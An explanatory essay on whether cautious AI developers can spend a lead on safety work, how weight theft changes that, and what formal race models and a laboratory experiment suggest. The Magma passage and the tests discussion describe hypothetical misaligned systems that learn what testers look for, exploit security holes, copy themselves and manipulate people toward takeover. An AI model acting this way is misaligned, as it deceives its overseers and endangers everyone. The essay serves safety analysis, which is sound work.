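# Can cautious AI developers stay ahead of incautious ones, and what would theft of model weights change?

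## What does the argument about a cautious lead say?

According to one argument in AI safety, a developer that takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously can safely stop to work on them only while it is ahead of less careful rivals. If it stops without a lead, a rival overtakes it and releases something more dangerous. Computer security also matters to this argument because a trained AI system is a set of very large files, and a rival that copies them may catch up without developing its own system.

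Suppose a company is four months ahead of its nearest competitor, and its newest system can do most of what its own researchers do. The system has behaved well in every test, but the researchers cannot tell whether that is because it is safe or because it has learned what testers look for. They want to pause for six months to find out. The competitor thinks the worry is overblown and will not pause. If it moves as fast as the careful company did, it will catch up in four months and be two months ahead by the end of the pause, perhaps with a system on the market that nobody has checked in the same way. The careful company can avoid falling behind by carrying on, but then it runs the risk that its own system is unsafe.

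### The terms

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. In a 2024 report, the research organisation RAND called weights the crown jewels of an AI developer's work because they stem from large investments in data, algorithms and compute (the chips and power available to train and run models). Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model and alter it. Weight theft means copying weights without the developer's consent, whether the thief is an outsider or an employee. Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods a developer uses to train and run its models, and a thief could take either the secrets or the weights without the other.

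A lead is how far one developer is ahead of another, measured in months of the leader's ordinary progress. A four-month lead means the follower is now where the leader was four months ago.

A cautious developer is willing to delay training or deployment to reduce the risk of catastrophe, even when the delay puts it at a real disadvantage. The safety delay is the time it gives up. An incautious developer would train or deploy a comparable system with little or no such delay. Caution is a matter of degree, and it depends on what a developer does rather than on its stated mission.

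Most of these writers have in mind a catastrophe caused by misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend. A misaligned and very capable system might work against the people trying to correct it, whereas a merely unreliable one makes mistakes.

### Magma and the minefield

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed the careful company's dilemma in two 2022 essays. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) imagines an AI company called Magma, which he borrowed from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma has good reason to think that it can build transformative AI within a year, meaning roughly AI that can do the work by which humans advance science and technology. It also has a head start of six months to two years before there is much chance of anyone else deploying such a system. Karnofsky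 assumed that figure to make the problem definite.

If Magma goes ahead, it faces what he calls action risk. Suppose it trains the system and uses it to make money or cure cancer. Magma may have unknowingly trained it to pursue some other goal, and once the system finds a way to disempower humans and take their resources, it does so. Unrestricted internet access might be enough, since the system could exploit security holes, copy itself and find people to manipulate.

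Inaction risk is the risk that someone else will build dangerous AI if Magma decides not to. Karnofsky thinks this risk is arguably greater than the risk of Magma causing a catastrophe itself, because a company that deploys when Magma holds back is likely to be less careful in general. He therefore advises Magma to lower the odds that others cause a catastrophe while avoiding causing one itself, rather than simply to stop or simply to hurry.

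The second essay, *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022), calls this the deployment problem and compares it to a race through a minefield. Each runner wants to be ahead, but anyone who moves too fast may step on a mine, and a single mine is big enough to endanger all the runners. This shared danger is the most important part of the comparison, because it means a careful runner has to care how the others run. In an ordinary race, a reckless runner mainly endangers themselves, so a careful one can let them pass.

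Karnofsky assumes that transformative AI could arrive within decades, that there is a significant risk of misalignment, and that people may find it hard to tell whether a given system is misaligned. If the risk is not significant, Magma has no dilemma and can just deploy. The difficulty of detecting misalignment matters because if tests clearly showed that a system was dangerous, Magma could share the results with its rivals and with governments, and many of them would presumably slow down without anyone having to outrun them.

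### The premises

Put as a chain, the argument runs as follows.

1. Making a powerful AI system safe takes time beyond the time it takes to build. How much time it takes determines how long a lead would be enough.
2. At least one rival will use that time to press on, and will deploy a comparable system with less care. Formal models of races ask why competing developers cut safety, and whether a lead changes that.
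3. A cautious developer can therefore take the time only while it is ahead. This is of practical use only if leads of sufficient length exist and if the developers who hold them are in fact cautious. The word "only" also has to survive a further question, whether developers can gain time without staying ahead.
4. A rival that steals the leader's weights draws level without doing the work, so theft removes the lead. Here the tests are what a thief really gains from a copy, how well developers protect their weights, and how easily less careful developers could catch up by other means.

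The claim that safety takes extra time rests on a problem with testing. When a system misbehaves, its developer can train the behaviour away. Karnofsky worries that the same training would teach the system to misbehave only where it could succeed. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of safety. Making a system safe enough to sell might take much less work, and different work, than making one with no hidden risk of catastrophe, and a rival could skip the extra work. Even if safety took only about 10 per cent more effort, he wrote in the minefield essay, the situation would look nerve-wracking, because so many players might try to build such systems without putting in the 10 per cent.

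The claim about rivals is open to dispute because a rival might press on for two different reasons. It may fear being overtaken and wish that everyone would slow down, or it may simply want to go fast. The first case is a coordination failure, which an agreement could in principle fix. In a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky argued emphatically that AI is mostly the second case. In his view, too many of the players do not believe in the risks or do not mind them. If Anthropic, the AI company where he now works, announced that it was slowing down, he thought they would be pleased, because they would be more likely to win and would find it easier to recruit. He expected that if everyone who shares his worries left the industry, progress would slow slightly, mainly because the industry would lose their labour.

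This is one informed person's reading of other people's motives, and he offered no measurements to support it. If he is right, the premise about rivals holds, and a company that stops alone gains little by its example. But any company can make this kind of argument, including those that the others regard as reckless. Karnofsky himself acknowledged the problem in 2022, noting in the minefield essay that a developer could easily be biased towards thinking its own systems safer than everyone else's.

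Anthropic has since built this reasoning into its own rules. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company argues in the 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would fall behind if it slowed down to put safeguards in place while others did not. The company says that less responsible developers could then take the lead, and that it would lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky led the drafting of that policy, and 80,000 Hours has disclosed that his wife is Anthropic's president and a co-founder. The argument may still be right, but these interests are a reason to ask for evidence on each premise from people with less at stake.

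*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the most compact version of the claim that only a leader has time to be cautious. Amodei hopes that research into the inner workings of AI models will one day allow something like a brain scan for misalignment. He argued that if the United States and other democracies have a clear lead as they approach very powerful AI, they may be able to "spend" part of it on improving this research before they go on. A lead of one or two years could decide whether the scan works in time. If the United States and China reach very powerful AI at the same time, he expects geopolitical pressure to make any slowdown "essentially impossible".

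The lead Amodei describes belongs to a group of countries, and the companies inside a country can't automatically use its lead. If two American companies are level with each other and both are two years ahead of China, neither can stop for six months without losing ground to the other, unless they agree to stop together or their government makes them. Amodei would also bet on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but he thought that extremely powerful systems might exist as early as 2026 or 2027. A lead of a year or two closes only part of that gap. He answers that the research is not all-or-nothing and that each advance improves the odds somewhat, which is a weaker claim than that a lead ensures safety, but easier to defend.

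Jeffrey Ladish, then on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim, a governance researcher, connected theft to this argument in 2022. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, they warned that incautious developers could obtain powerful systems by hacking other groups, and that the attackers would probably include state hackers, who are among the most capable. They expected good security to make it harder for incautious developers to get such systems and to ease the competitive pressure on everyone else. That pressure can exist even if nobody ever steals anything, because a company that believes its work could leak at any moment has less reason to wait.

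### How much time a lead buys

A little arithmetic makes the argument easier to test. What follows is a deliberate simplification and comes from no published model.

The lead, L, is measured in months of the leader's ordinary progress. The follower's speed, r, is the rate at which it progresses by its own work, as a fraction of the leader's ordinary rate. If the leader stops completely, the follower makes up r months of the lead each calendar month, so it catches up after L/r months.

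The company in the opening case has a four-month lead (L = 4). If it stops for six months and its competitor moves at the speed the company did (r = 1), the competitor draws level after four months and then overtakes it. If the competitor moves at half that speed (r = 0.5), it needs eight months to draw level, so the company can stop for six months and still have a one-month lead. The break-even point for a six-month stop is r = 2/3. If L = 0, the company falls behind as soon as it stops, provided its rival is moving at all. On the simplest view, the theft of a leader's newest weights would reduce its lead over the thief to zero.

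The follower's speed thus matters as much as the lead, and it may change when the leader stops. If Karnofsky is right that rivals would find recruiting easier, r goes up. If the follower has relied on ideas from the leader's products and publications, r probably goes down, because the leader no longer provides new ones.

The leader could also slow down rather than stop completely, continuing at a fraction s of its ordinary rate and putting the rest of its effort into safety. The gap then closes at a rate of r − s, and the follower catches up in L/(r − s) months. If the leader halves its pace, a four-month lead lasts eight months against a full-speed follower and indefinitely against a half-speed one. The lead required therefore depends heavily on whether safety work needs a full stop or can proceed alongside slower development.

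The follower catching up with the leader matters only as a proxy for the follower reaching a dangerous level of capability. A follower that starts four months behind and works at full speed reaches that level in three months if it lies one month of progress below the point where the leader stopped. If the level lies two months above that point, the follower takes six months, which is as long as the pause the company wanted. A leader that stops before its own systems are dangerous therefore has more time to work before its rival's systems become dangerous.

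### Ahead, first, and safe from the others

Discussions of the race tend to conflate being ahead in capability, deploying first, and keeping others from ever deploying something dangerous, though a developer can achieve one without the others.

The formula concerns only capability. A company can have the best model and spend half a year testing it while a rival skips its tests and sells public access to a weaker but still dangerous model. The rival then deploys first even though it is behind. Karnofsky measures Magma's head start by deployment, counting the months until someone else might put a comparable system to use. The gap between the developers' models in the laboratory is a different quantity, which outsiders cannot observe directly.

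Being first in either sense does not stop the rival. In the half-speed case, the competitor arrives in month eight instead of month four, with the same system and the same lack of care. If nothing else has changed by then, the careful company has only made its own system safer and postponed the other company's accident. The minefield image is a little misleading here, because the first runner to finish a footrace is done. Karnofsky asks whether cautious developers and governments can together contain the incautious developers, and he does not define success as finishing first. Containing them means stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe.

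For that purpose, Magma has to put its safe systems to use once it has them. Karnofsky's proposals include finding and patching security holes and helping governments detect dangerous projects. For these to work, Magma's safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, must be at least as powerful as the less safe systems that others might deploy. Karnofsky calls this a moving target because those other systems keep improving. He allows for many rounds in which Magma uses the systems it trusts to gain time to build stronger ones. Magma's lead may be long enough to cover one safety delay but run out before the next.

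## Why do competing developers cut safety, and does a lead change that?

A developer whose AI causes a catastrophe suffers from it along with everyone else, so it has a reason to be careful whether it is ahead or behind. Economists and political scientists have modeled how competition can lead developers to cut safety anyway. Their models differ a good deal, but in nearly all of them precautions slow a developer down, and one that skimps on them is more likely to win.

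### A race in which safety costs speed

Much of this work goes back to a model from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins and builds its AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk, because the other teams never build their AI.

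A team gets 1 if its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with corner-cutting. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, which is enough to overtake anyone if μ is 0.5 but rarely enough if μ is 10.

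All the teams in this model dread a disaster equally, and they cut safety only because a team that cuts slightly more than its rivals may win. The model therefore describes rivals who fear being overtaken, but not those who would go fast anyway, who Karnofsky thinks are more common.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

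Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A team gets s on average from its own win and s(1 − e) from a rival's, so it gains se by winning in a rival's place. The expected gain from the cut is therefore εse/μ. The cut also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en), capped at 1. Safety falls as enmity or the number of teams rises.

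If each team knows its own capability, x, but nobody else's, similar reasoning gives s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Strong teams are more careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams take more risks. The strongest team still wins, so the risk is highest when even that team is weak.

When every team knows every team's capability, only the gap Δ between the best team and the second matters. The follower can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's safety, s. Its expected payoff is then just under s − Δ, the probability that its AI works. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The follower therefore gains nothing by undercutting as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest such level, s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e.

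The table shows the probability of disaster that the formulas imply for three races, averaged over the capabilities the teams might have.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest state throughout, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. Full knowledge is dangerous because some teams learn that they are nearly tied. Partial knowledge can be safer or more dangerous than full knowledge, depending on enmity and on how much capability matters.

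### A gap of 0.3 and a gap of almost nothing

If two teams know each other's capabilities, with e = 0.5 and a capability gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be about 0.4, compared with 0.35 if it let the leader win. When the leader chooses 0.6, the follower's expected payoff is 0.3 either way, so it has no reason to undercut the leader's safety level.

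If the gap shrinks to 0.01, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.02, and the chance of disaster is 98 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss theft, so treating this second case as theft is an addition to their work. That interpretation fits if the rival copies everything the leader has and the leader knows about it, because a leader that never notices the theft has no reason to change its plans.

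The paper doesn't specify a unit of time either, but its example can be converted into months. Suppose full precautions would take ten months. The gap of 0.3 is then a three-month lead, and the leader spends six months on safety. It can spend more than its lead because the follower, in equilibrium, also spends three months on precautions. After the theft, the leader spends about six days on safety. In general, a lead of L months allows L/e months of precautions in this model, up to the full ten.

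If the follower takes no precautions, the leader wins only by keeping its own safety below Δ, so it can spend just under three months on safety, however low the enmity. The simple arithmetic of leads gives the same figure for a follower that moves at the leader's ordinary speed. How long a leader can spend on safety therefore depends on the follower's caution as well as its speed, and a leader that wrongly believes its rival is careful would plan for six months and lose.

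### Luck, and the harm that losers can do

The jump from 40 to 98 per cent rests on the extreme assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its advantage. In the preliminary draft *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) instead model a contest between two teams in which a higher score only improves the odds of winning. They call the strength of this effect decisiveness, m. An advantage of d multiplies a team's odds by exp(md). At m = 8, an advantage of 0.1, which is one month in the ten-month example, gives odds of about 2.2 to 1. As m grows without limit, their model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

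The following figures for the same example at m = 8 come from solving the paper's equations and do not appear in the paper. With a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety of 0.71 and the follower 0.53, the leader wins 72 per cent of the time, and the overall chance of disaster is 34 per cent. With no gap, both choose 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. A theft that closes the gap still makes this race more dangerous, but it no longer turns a fair chance of avoiding disaster into near-certain disaster. When the teams are tied, the equations give a safety of 2/(me), so at e = 0.5 both would take full precautions in any race with m of 4 or less.

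Much therefore depends on whether AI development is a decisive race. Emery and colleagues suggest that it would be if progress comes mainly from adding computing power to known algorithms, because the gap between leader and follower would then have more effect on who wins. If researchers are unsure which algorithms will work, luck matters more and cutting corners helps less.

Whether secrecy improves safety also depends on decisiveness (m). When rivals learn each other's capabilities, those who find they are far apart feel less pressure to cut corners, while those who find they are close cut more. In one of the paper's simulations (μ = 1.44, e = 0.9), full knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, the added caution among rivals who are far apart outweighs the extra corner-cutting among those who are close.

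Emery and colleagues also objected to the assumption that only the winner's safety matters, since a losing team may have a powerful and badly tested system too. They made the overall risk depend on a weighted sum of both teams' precautions, and found that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions count for more. This is because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which cut safety more, and because each team can free-ride on the other's care. The change brings the model closer to Karnofsky's account of Magma, in which a careful leader deals with only part of the danger by winning.

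### When the follower gambles

The political scientist Robert Trager also co-wrote *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary draft, which models two states racing to use a risky technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In each period it may move up a level, and it chooses whether to deploy the technology or wait until it understands it better. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better. Deployment at level 3 is safe and certain to work. At lower levels, it may win the race, fail harmlessly, or cause a disaster that hurts both states. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is always less than 1.

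Stafford and colleagues compared a gap, where one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1, to a tie, where both are at level 2. They used the least dangerous equilibrium each time, so their results describe the best case. The comparison depends on the product of enmity and "low-tech performance", the chance that a single deployment of the cruder technology settles the race one way or the other. They found the following pattern for a wide range of assumptions.

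- If the product is very small, at most twice the risk of a cautious deployment, both states wait for level 3 and there is no disaster.
- If it is somewhat larger, the follower still waits until it has caught up. The tie is then more dangerous than the gap.
- If it is large, the follower deploys technology that it barely understands, because this is its best chance of not losing. The gap is then more dangerous than the tie. If the follower catches up, it can get the same performance more safely and becomes more cautious.

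A lead can let the leader be safer, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it can also give a desperate follower a reason to gamble by cutting safety. The leader may then take more risk itself, since winning quickly is one way to stop the follower from causing a disaster. The follower's gamble is harmless if it is too far behind to have any real chance, and most worrying if it could win by cutting corners and hates losing.

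The two models differ on what happens when competitors are tied because states in the later model can wait for a safe technology. Two tied states each have a reasonable chance of reaching it first, and they would give up that chance by rushing. The older model has no safe technology to wait for, and the slightest cut in safety is enough to win a tied race.

Stafford and colleagues applied their result to a world in which hacking makes secrets impossible to keep. Two bitter rivals would take less risk if they were level than if one trailed. But openness would also make capable competitors of followers who had no hope of winning, which could raise the risk dramatically, and a state with a temporary advantage would have a reason to take more risk while it lasts. This last effect weakens the cautious-lead argument, because a leader that expects theft may use its lead to deploy early instead of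 using it for safety.

A state that catches up in this model has gained understanding, which makes its deployments less risky. A thief who copies the weights may have the leader's system without the leader's knowledge of how it behaves. The model therefore does not show that stealing weights could make a bitter race safer by producing a tie. It excludes the thief's case, because no state can deploy a version above its own knowledge level. But it does make deployment riskier the closer a state gets to the limit of what it understands, which suggests that a thief would be more dangerous than a rival that caught up through its own research.

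Safety improvements can increase the overall risk here as well, though lower enmity never does. In one of the paper's examples, with a gap between the states and e = 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version if the risk of doing so is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, both hold back while the gap lasts. Research that lowered the risk of each such deployment from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore increase the risk of the race as a whole, because the states would deploy versions they would otherwise have held back.

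### More rivals and a bigger prize

Companies are rarely hostile to each other in the way states sometimes are, so recent economic models examine the number of firms and the size of the prize as sources of pressure to cut safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas. Each firm divides a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and raises the risk that AGI, when it comes, is catastrophic.

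They also found that a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, because a firm that drops out gives up its own chance of the prize without removing the danger, since the others carry on. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers catastrophic risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the same critical level. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating AGI as an investment that firms must decide when to make, and introduces the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which they rush into a losing project.

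Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the different reasons for racing. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose a constant share of compute to devote to making their models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them have at stake, and arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both figures are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan uses them as illustrations.

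A company will accept another month of delay only if it removes enough risk. Gan measures the minimum reduction in percentage points of cumulative hazard, which for small amounts is close to the probability of catastrophe. For a company in the race, this minimum is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ is how strongly the prize rewards arriving early, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry has at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the sum breaks down as follows.

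| Reason for wanting speed | Percentage points a month |
|---|---|
| Later profits are worth less than earlier ones | 0.25 |
| Each company counts only a third of the hazard it adds | 0.50 |
| Arriving earlier takes the prize from the others | 7.5 |
| Total | about 8.3 |

If one rule set the same research share for all three companies, only the first reason would remain. They would then accept a month's delay for a thirty-third of the benefit they would otherwise require. The period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the risk would fall from 75 to 6 per cent.

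Removing only the contest for the prize would lower the risk to 12 per cent, closing 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. But the two competitive forces multiply each other, so the contest's share of the gap depends on which force is removed first. If each company first had to count all the hazard it adds, the risk would fall to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards would close only 39 per cent of the original gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 per cent, or 44 per cent if full speed carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75.

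The share attributed to the contest also depends partly on Gan's assumptions. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their compute into research, then chose the value of κ that produces this result, so the contest accounts for whatever the other reasons leave unexplained. The exercise still shows that impatience and the neglect of harm to others fall far short of explaining such fast racing if the danger is as great as 75 per cent.

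Gan also models what happens when one of the three companies slows down alone. If it cuts its research to the level set by the common rule, the other two slow from 50 per cent of their compute to 35, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction the rule would achieve. With a smaller prize, the rivals would at first respond to a little restraint by speeding up. Extra safety effort also loses part of its effect when speed is unrestricted, as Gan argues it is under the White House accord of September 2026. If all three companies put 25 per cent of compute into safety research instead of 5, they also race harder, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent.

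The companies in this model start level and cannot change pace when they see that they are ahead or behind. The model can therefore help explain why they race, but not whether a lead would let one of them stop. It is more useful for understanding theft that brings another company to the frontier, which resembles adding a company to the model. A third racing company raises the risk from 53 to 75 per cent, and a fourth raises it to 81 per cent.

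Gan finds that if all companies immediately published every finding about capabilities, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, since none could get ahead of the others. This seems to conflict with the idea that theft is dangerous because it closes the gap, but a theft closes the gap only once. Afterward, either the thief or the victim can pull ahead again by moving faster, so the contest continues. Gan adds that real publication would also fall short, because companies would release findings late and keep some of them private.

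According to Gan's summary, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold while both face the same risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing indefinitely when the risk is low, but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is safest, but the teams in their model choose only once, whereas firms pacing themselves over time presumably need to see that the other is holding back too. Secrecy may weaken the temptation to cut corners and still make a mutual slowdown harder to sustain.

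### A laboratory race

The analysis so far concerns what rational players would do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Of the 471 people they recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against another participant's company. In every round, each player chose either SAFE, which moved them forward one step, or UNSAFE, which moved them forward one and a half. After the fifth round, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round.

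The unsafe choice also paid more. In each round, two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player chose UNSAFE, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end received a further 100 points, worth £2. The winner then risked losing all their earnings from the race to a setback. This risk was proportional to how often they had chosen UNSAFE, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

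The researchers' main predictions, registered in advance, failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more careful than those facing 60 per cent. After the first round, both groups chose UNSAFE about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent in a 10 per cent group that the researchers added later. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

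The result in the title comes from an analysis the researchers ran afterwards. When both players had chosen SAFE in the previous round, each step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing UNSAFE by about a third, enough to turn a 50 per cent chance into about 57 per cent. The estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant without an adjustment for players' first-round choices (p = 0.11). The regression coefficients also imply that, after choosing UNSAFE themselves, players who were further behind were somewhat less likely to choose it again. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that falling behind makes people take risks.

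The experiment is better evidence that people copy each other. When a player had chosen SAFE in the previous round and the opponent had chosen UNSAFE, the player's odds of choosing UNSAFE were about 80 per cent higher than if both had chosen SAFE. That would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing UNSAFE to about 65 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that even this is only an association, because each choice depends on the whole history of the game. If the pattern carries over to companies, a single careless developer could make others less careful, including one that is well ahead.

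### From players to companies

In the experiment, unlike in AI development, only the player who took the risk could suffer the setback, and two unsafe players earned more per round than two safe ones. This difference matters more than the small stakes, because the models are about disasters that hurt everyone. Some players might have been more careful if their choices had endangered the other person, or less careful if they had not had to bear the whole loss themselves. Executives also have to consider colleagues, regulators and their reputations, and they have months to decide rather than two minutes.

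The models leave out developers' uncertainty and disagreement about how dangerous their systems are, which the cautious-lead argument treats as central. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the follower holds back because it knows exactly how likely it is to cause a disaster and wants to avoid one. A company that thinks the danger is negligible has no such reason to hold back, however much it would regret a catastrophe. Persuading it that the danger is real would do more to make it careful than reducing its enmity toward competitors. If many developers are like this, as Karnofsky believes, the models underestimate how hard rivals will push, and a lead gives the leader less time than they imply.

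In other ways, the models are probably too pessimistic. Some safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, so not every precaution slows development. AI companies can also share a market, and one that comes second does not usually lose everything. Both factors weaken the incentive to cut safety, but they apply less to a race between governments that expect the winner to dominate the loser, or to a race for a system so powerful that its first owner could shut the others out.

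Rivals who mind losing less take fewer risks, and this finding holds under most changes of assumption. The finding that a larger lead makes the leader safer depends more on the set-up, although it holds both with and without luck in the example above. A lead makes the follower gamble only if the follower is both capable and desperate, and the laboratory evidence for this is thin. Where real companies stand is unknown, because Armstrong, Emery, Stafford and Gan all chose their main values to illustrate a mechanism and did not estimate them from companies' behaviour. The size of the gap also has to be converted into time to be useful. A gap of 0.3 is a lead of three months if full precautions take ten months, and of almost eleven months if they take three years.

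## How long a lead would be enough, and how long are the leads now?

Nobody has measured how long a safety delay would have to be, because no developer has yet built a system that can do most of its researchers' work and had to make it safe. The published figures are judgements about what people could get done in a given time, and they range from almost no time to several decades. Most measurements of current leads compare the best private models with models that anyone can download, rather than a careful company with its nearest rival.

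### What each amount of time allows

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, ordered plans by the political will they need, meaning how much governments and companies would have to give up for safety. Each plan has less time when there is less political will.

Plan A needs strong international cooperation, which would provide about ten years, enough for heavy investment in safety research while capabilities grow slowly and under control. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years for a concentrated safety effort. Amodei hopes to use a similar national lead, of a year or two, for interpretability.

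Plan C relies on the leading company alone, which has a lead of two to nine months and uses that time to work on misalignment. The company aims for a quick handover, in which it lets AI systems run most research and safety work, and accepts that this handover may be "janky". In Plan D, the company as a whole gives up almost no time, but a small team inside it has a little compute and tries to use the company's AI systems to do safety research and prepare a plausibly safe handover. Plan E applies when hardly anyone is working on the problem, so the best use of effort is to build the political will for something better.

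Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. Extra time accounts for only part of the difference, because a world that carried out Plan A would also have governments that took the danger seriously and companies that obeyed them. His figures therefore don't show how much an extra month would reduce the risk.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 according to Axios' *First look* (2026), describes the ten-year case in detail. In this scenario, the United States and China act to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but does not predict that it will happen. In an interview summarised in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the scenario, explained why months would not be enough. He thinks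 alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months.

Some readers of the scenario think ten years is too short. In the discussion after its announcement, one commenter favoured restricting the supply of compute instead of suppressing new methods, and thought this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. Another argued that humanity may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. If so, no lead that a company or country could plausibly hold would be long enough, and the argument for staying ahead becomes much weaker.

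Some projects also need a minimum amount of time, however many people or AI systems work on them. One is whole brain emulation, which would copy human minds into software so that they could check AI research as fast as AI systems produce it. Greenblatt has guessed, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years after fairly powerful AI arrives, given a massive effort that might cost trillions of dollars. So a company with a nine-month lead can more or less rule it out.

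At the other extreme, in *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris described what Plan D might look like. He imagined a company in which about ten employees are seriously worried about misalignment and control perhaps 3 per cent of its compute. They can introduce only measures that need few resources and do not get in anyone else's way. A commenter objected that hardly any useful measures stay out of other people's way, and put the team's likely share of compute at 0.3 per cent.

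Such a team could work at the company that is furthest ahead. Shlegeris thinks it quite plausible that a clear leader would be this irresponsible. Its lead might then be a year long and still give the ten employees no extra time. The time available for safety is therefore the company's lead or the delay its management is willing to accept, whichever is shorter.

These estimates come from a small group of people who work together and discuss each other's drafts, so their broad agreement that a few months is very little time is one considered view rather than several independent ones.

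### How a company might spend a lead of 1 to 12 months

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, two of *AI 2040*'s six named authors, wrote an alignment roadmap, published as a supplement to it, on what a company in the position of Plan C should do with its time. They call the roadmap a very rough draft. It assumes that the company is 1 to 12 months ahead and that its leaders will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of a takeover, such as slowing down for several months. It also assumes that the leaders nevertheless lean towards going ahead, and will run a large risk of takeover to improve their chances of winning.

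Greenblatt and Larsen advise such a company to keep going until its systems are capable enough, in principle, to take over both AI research and the continuing work of keeping AI safe, rather than stopping before they become dangerous. They say it should then stop and use most of its lead to make those systems trustworthy enough for the handover.

The main reason to pause late is that AI systems can do more of the safety research by then. A month-long pause yields more work if AI has already made researchers several times as productive. The company can also study the systems it is worried about, whereas lessons from weaker ones might not carry over.

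Greenblatt expects AI to speed up safety research less than capability research, because safety questions are more confused and the answers are harder to check. In one estimate, he assumed that if AI multiplies the labour on capability research by x, it multiplies the labour on safety research by x to the power of 0.6. The following figures apply that formula to a four-month pause.

| Multiplier for capability research | Multiplier for safety research | Safety work in four months, at the pace of unaided humans |
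|---|---|---|
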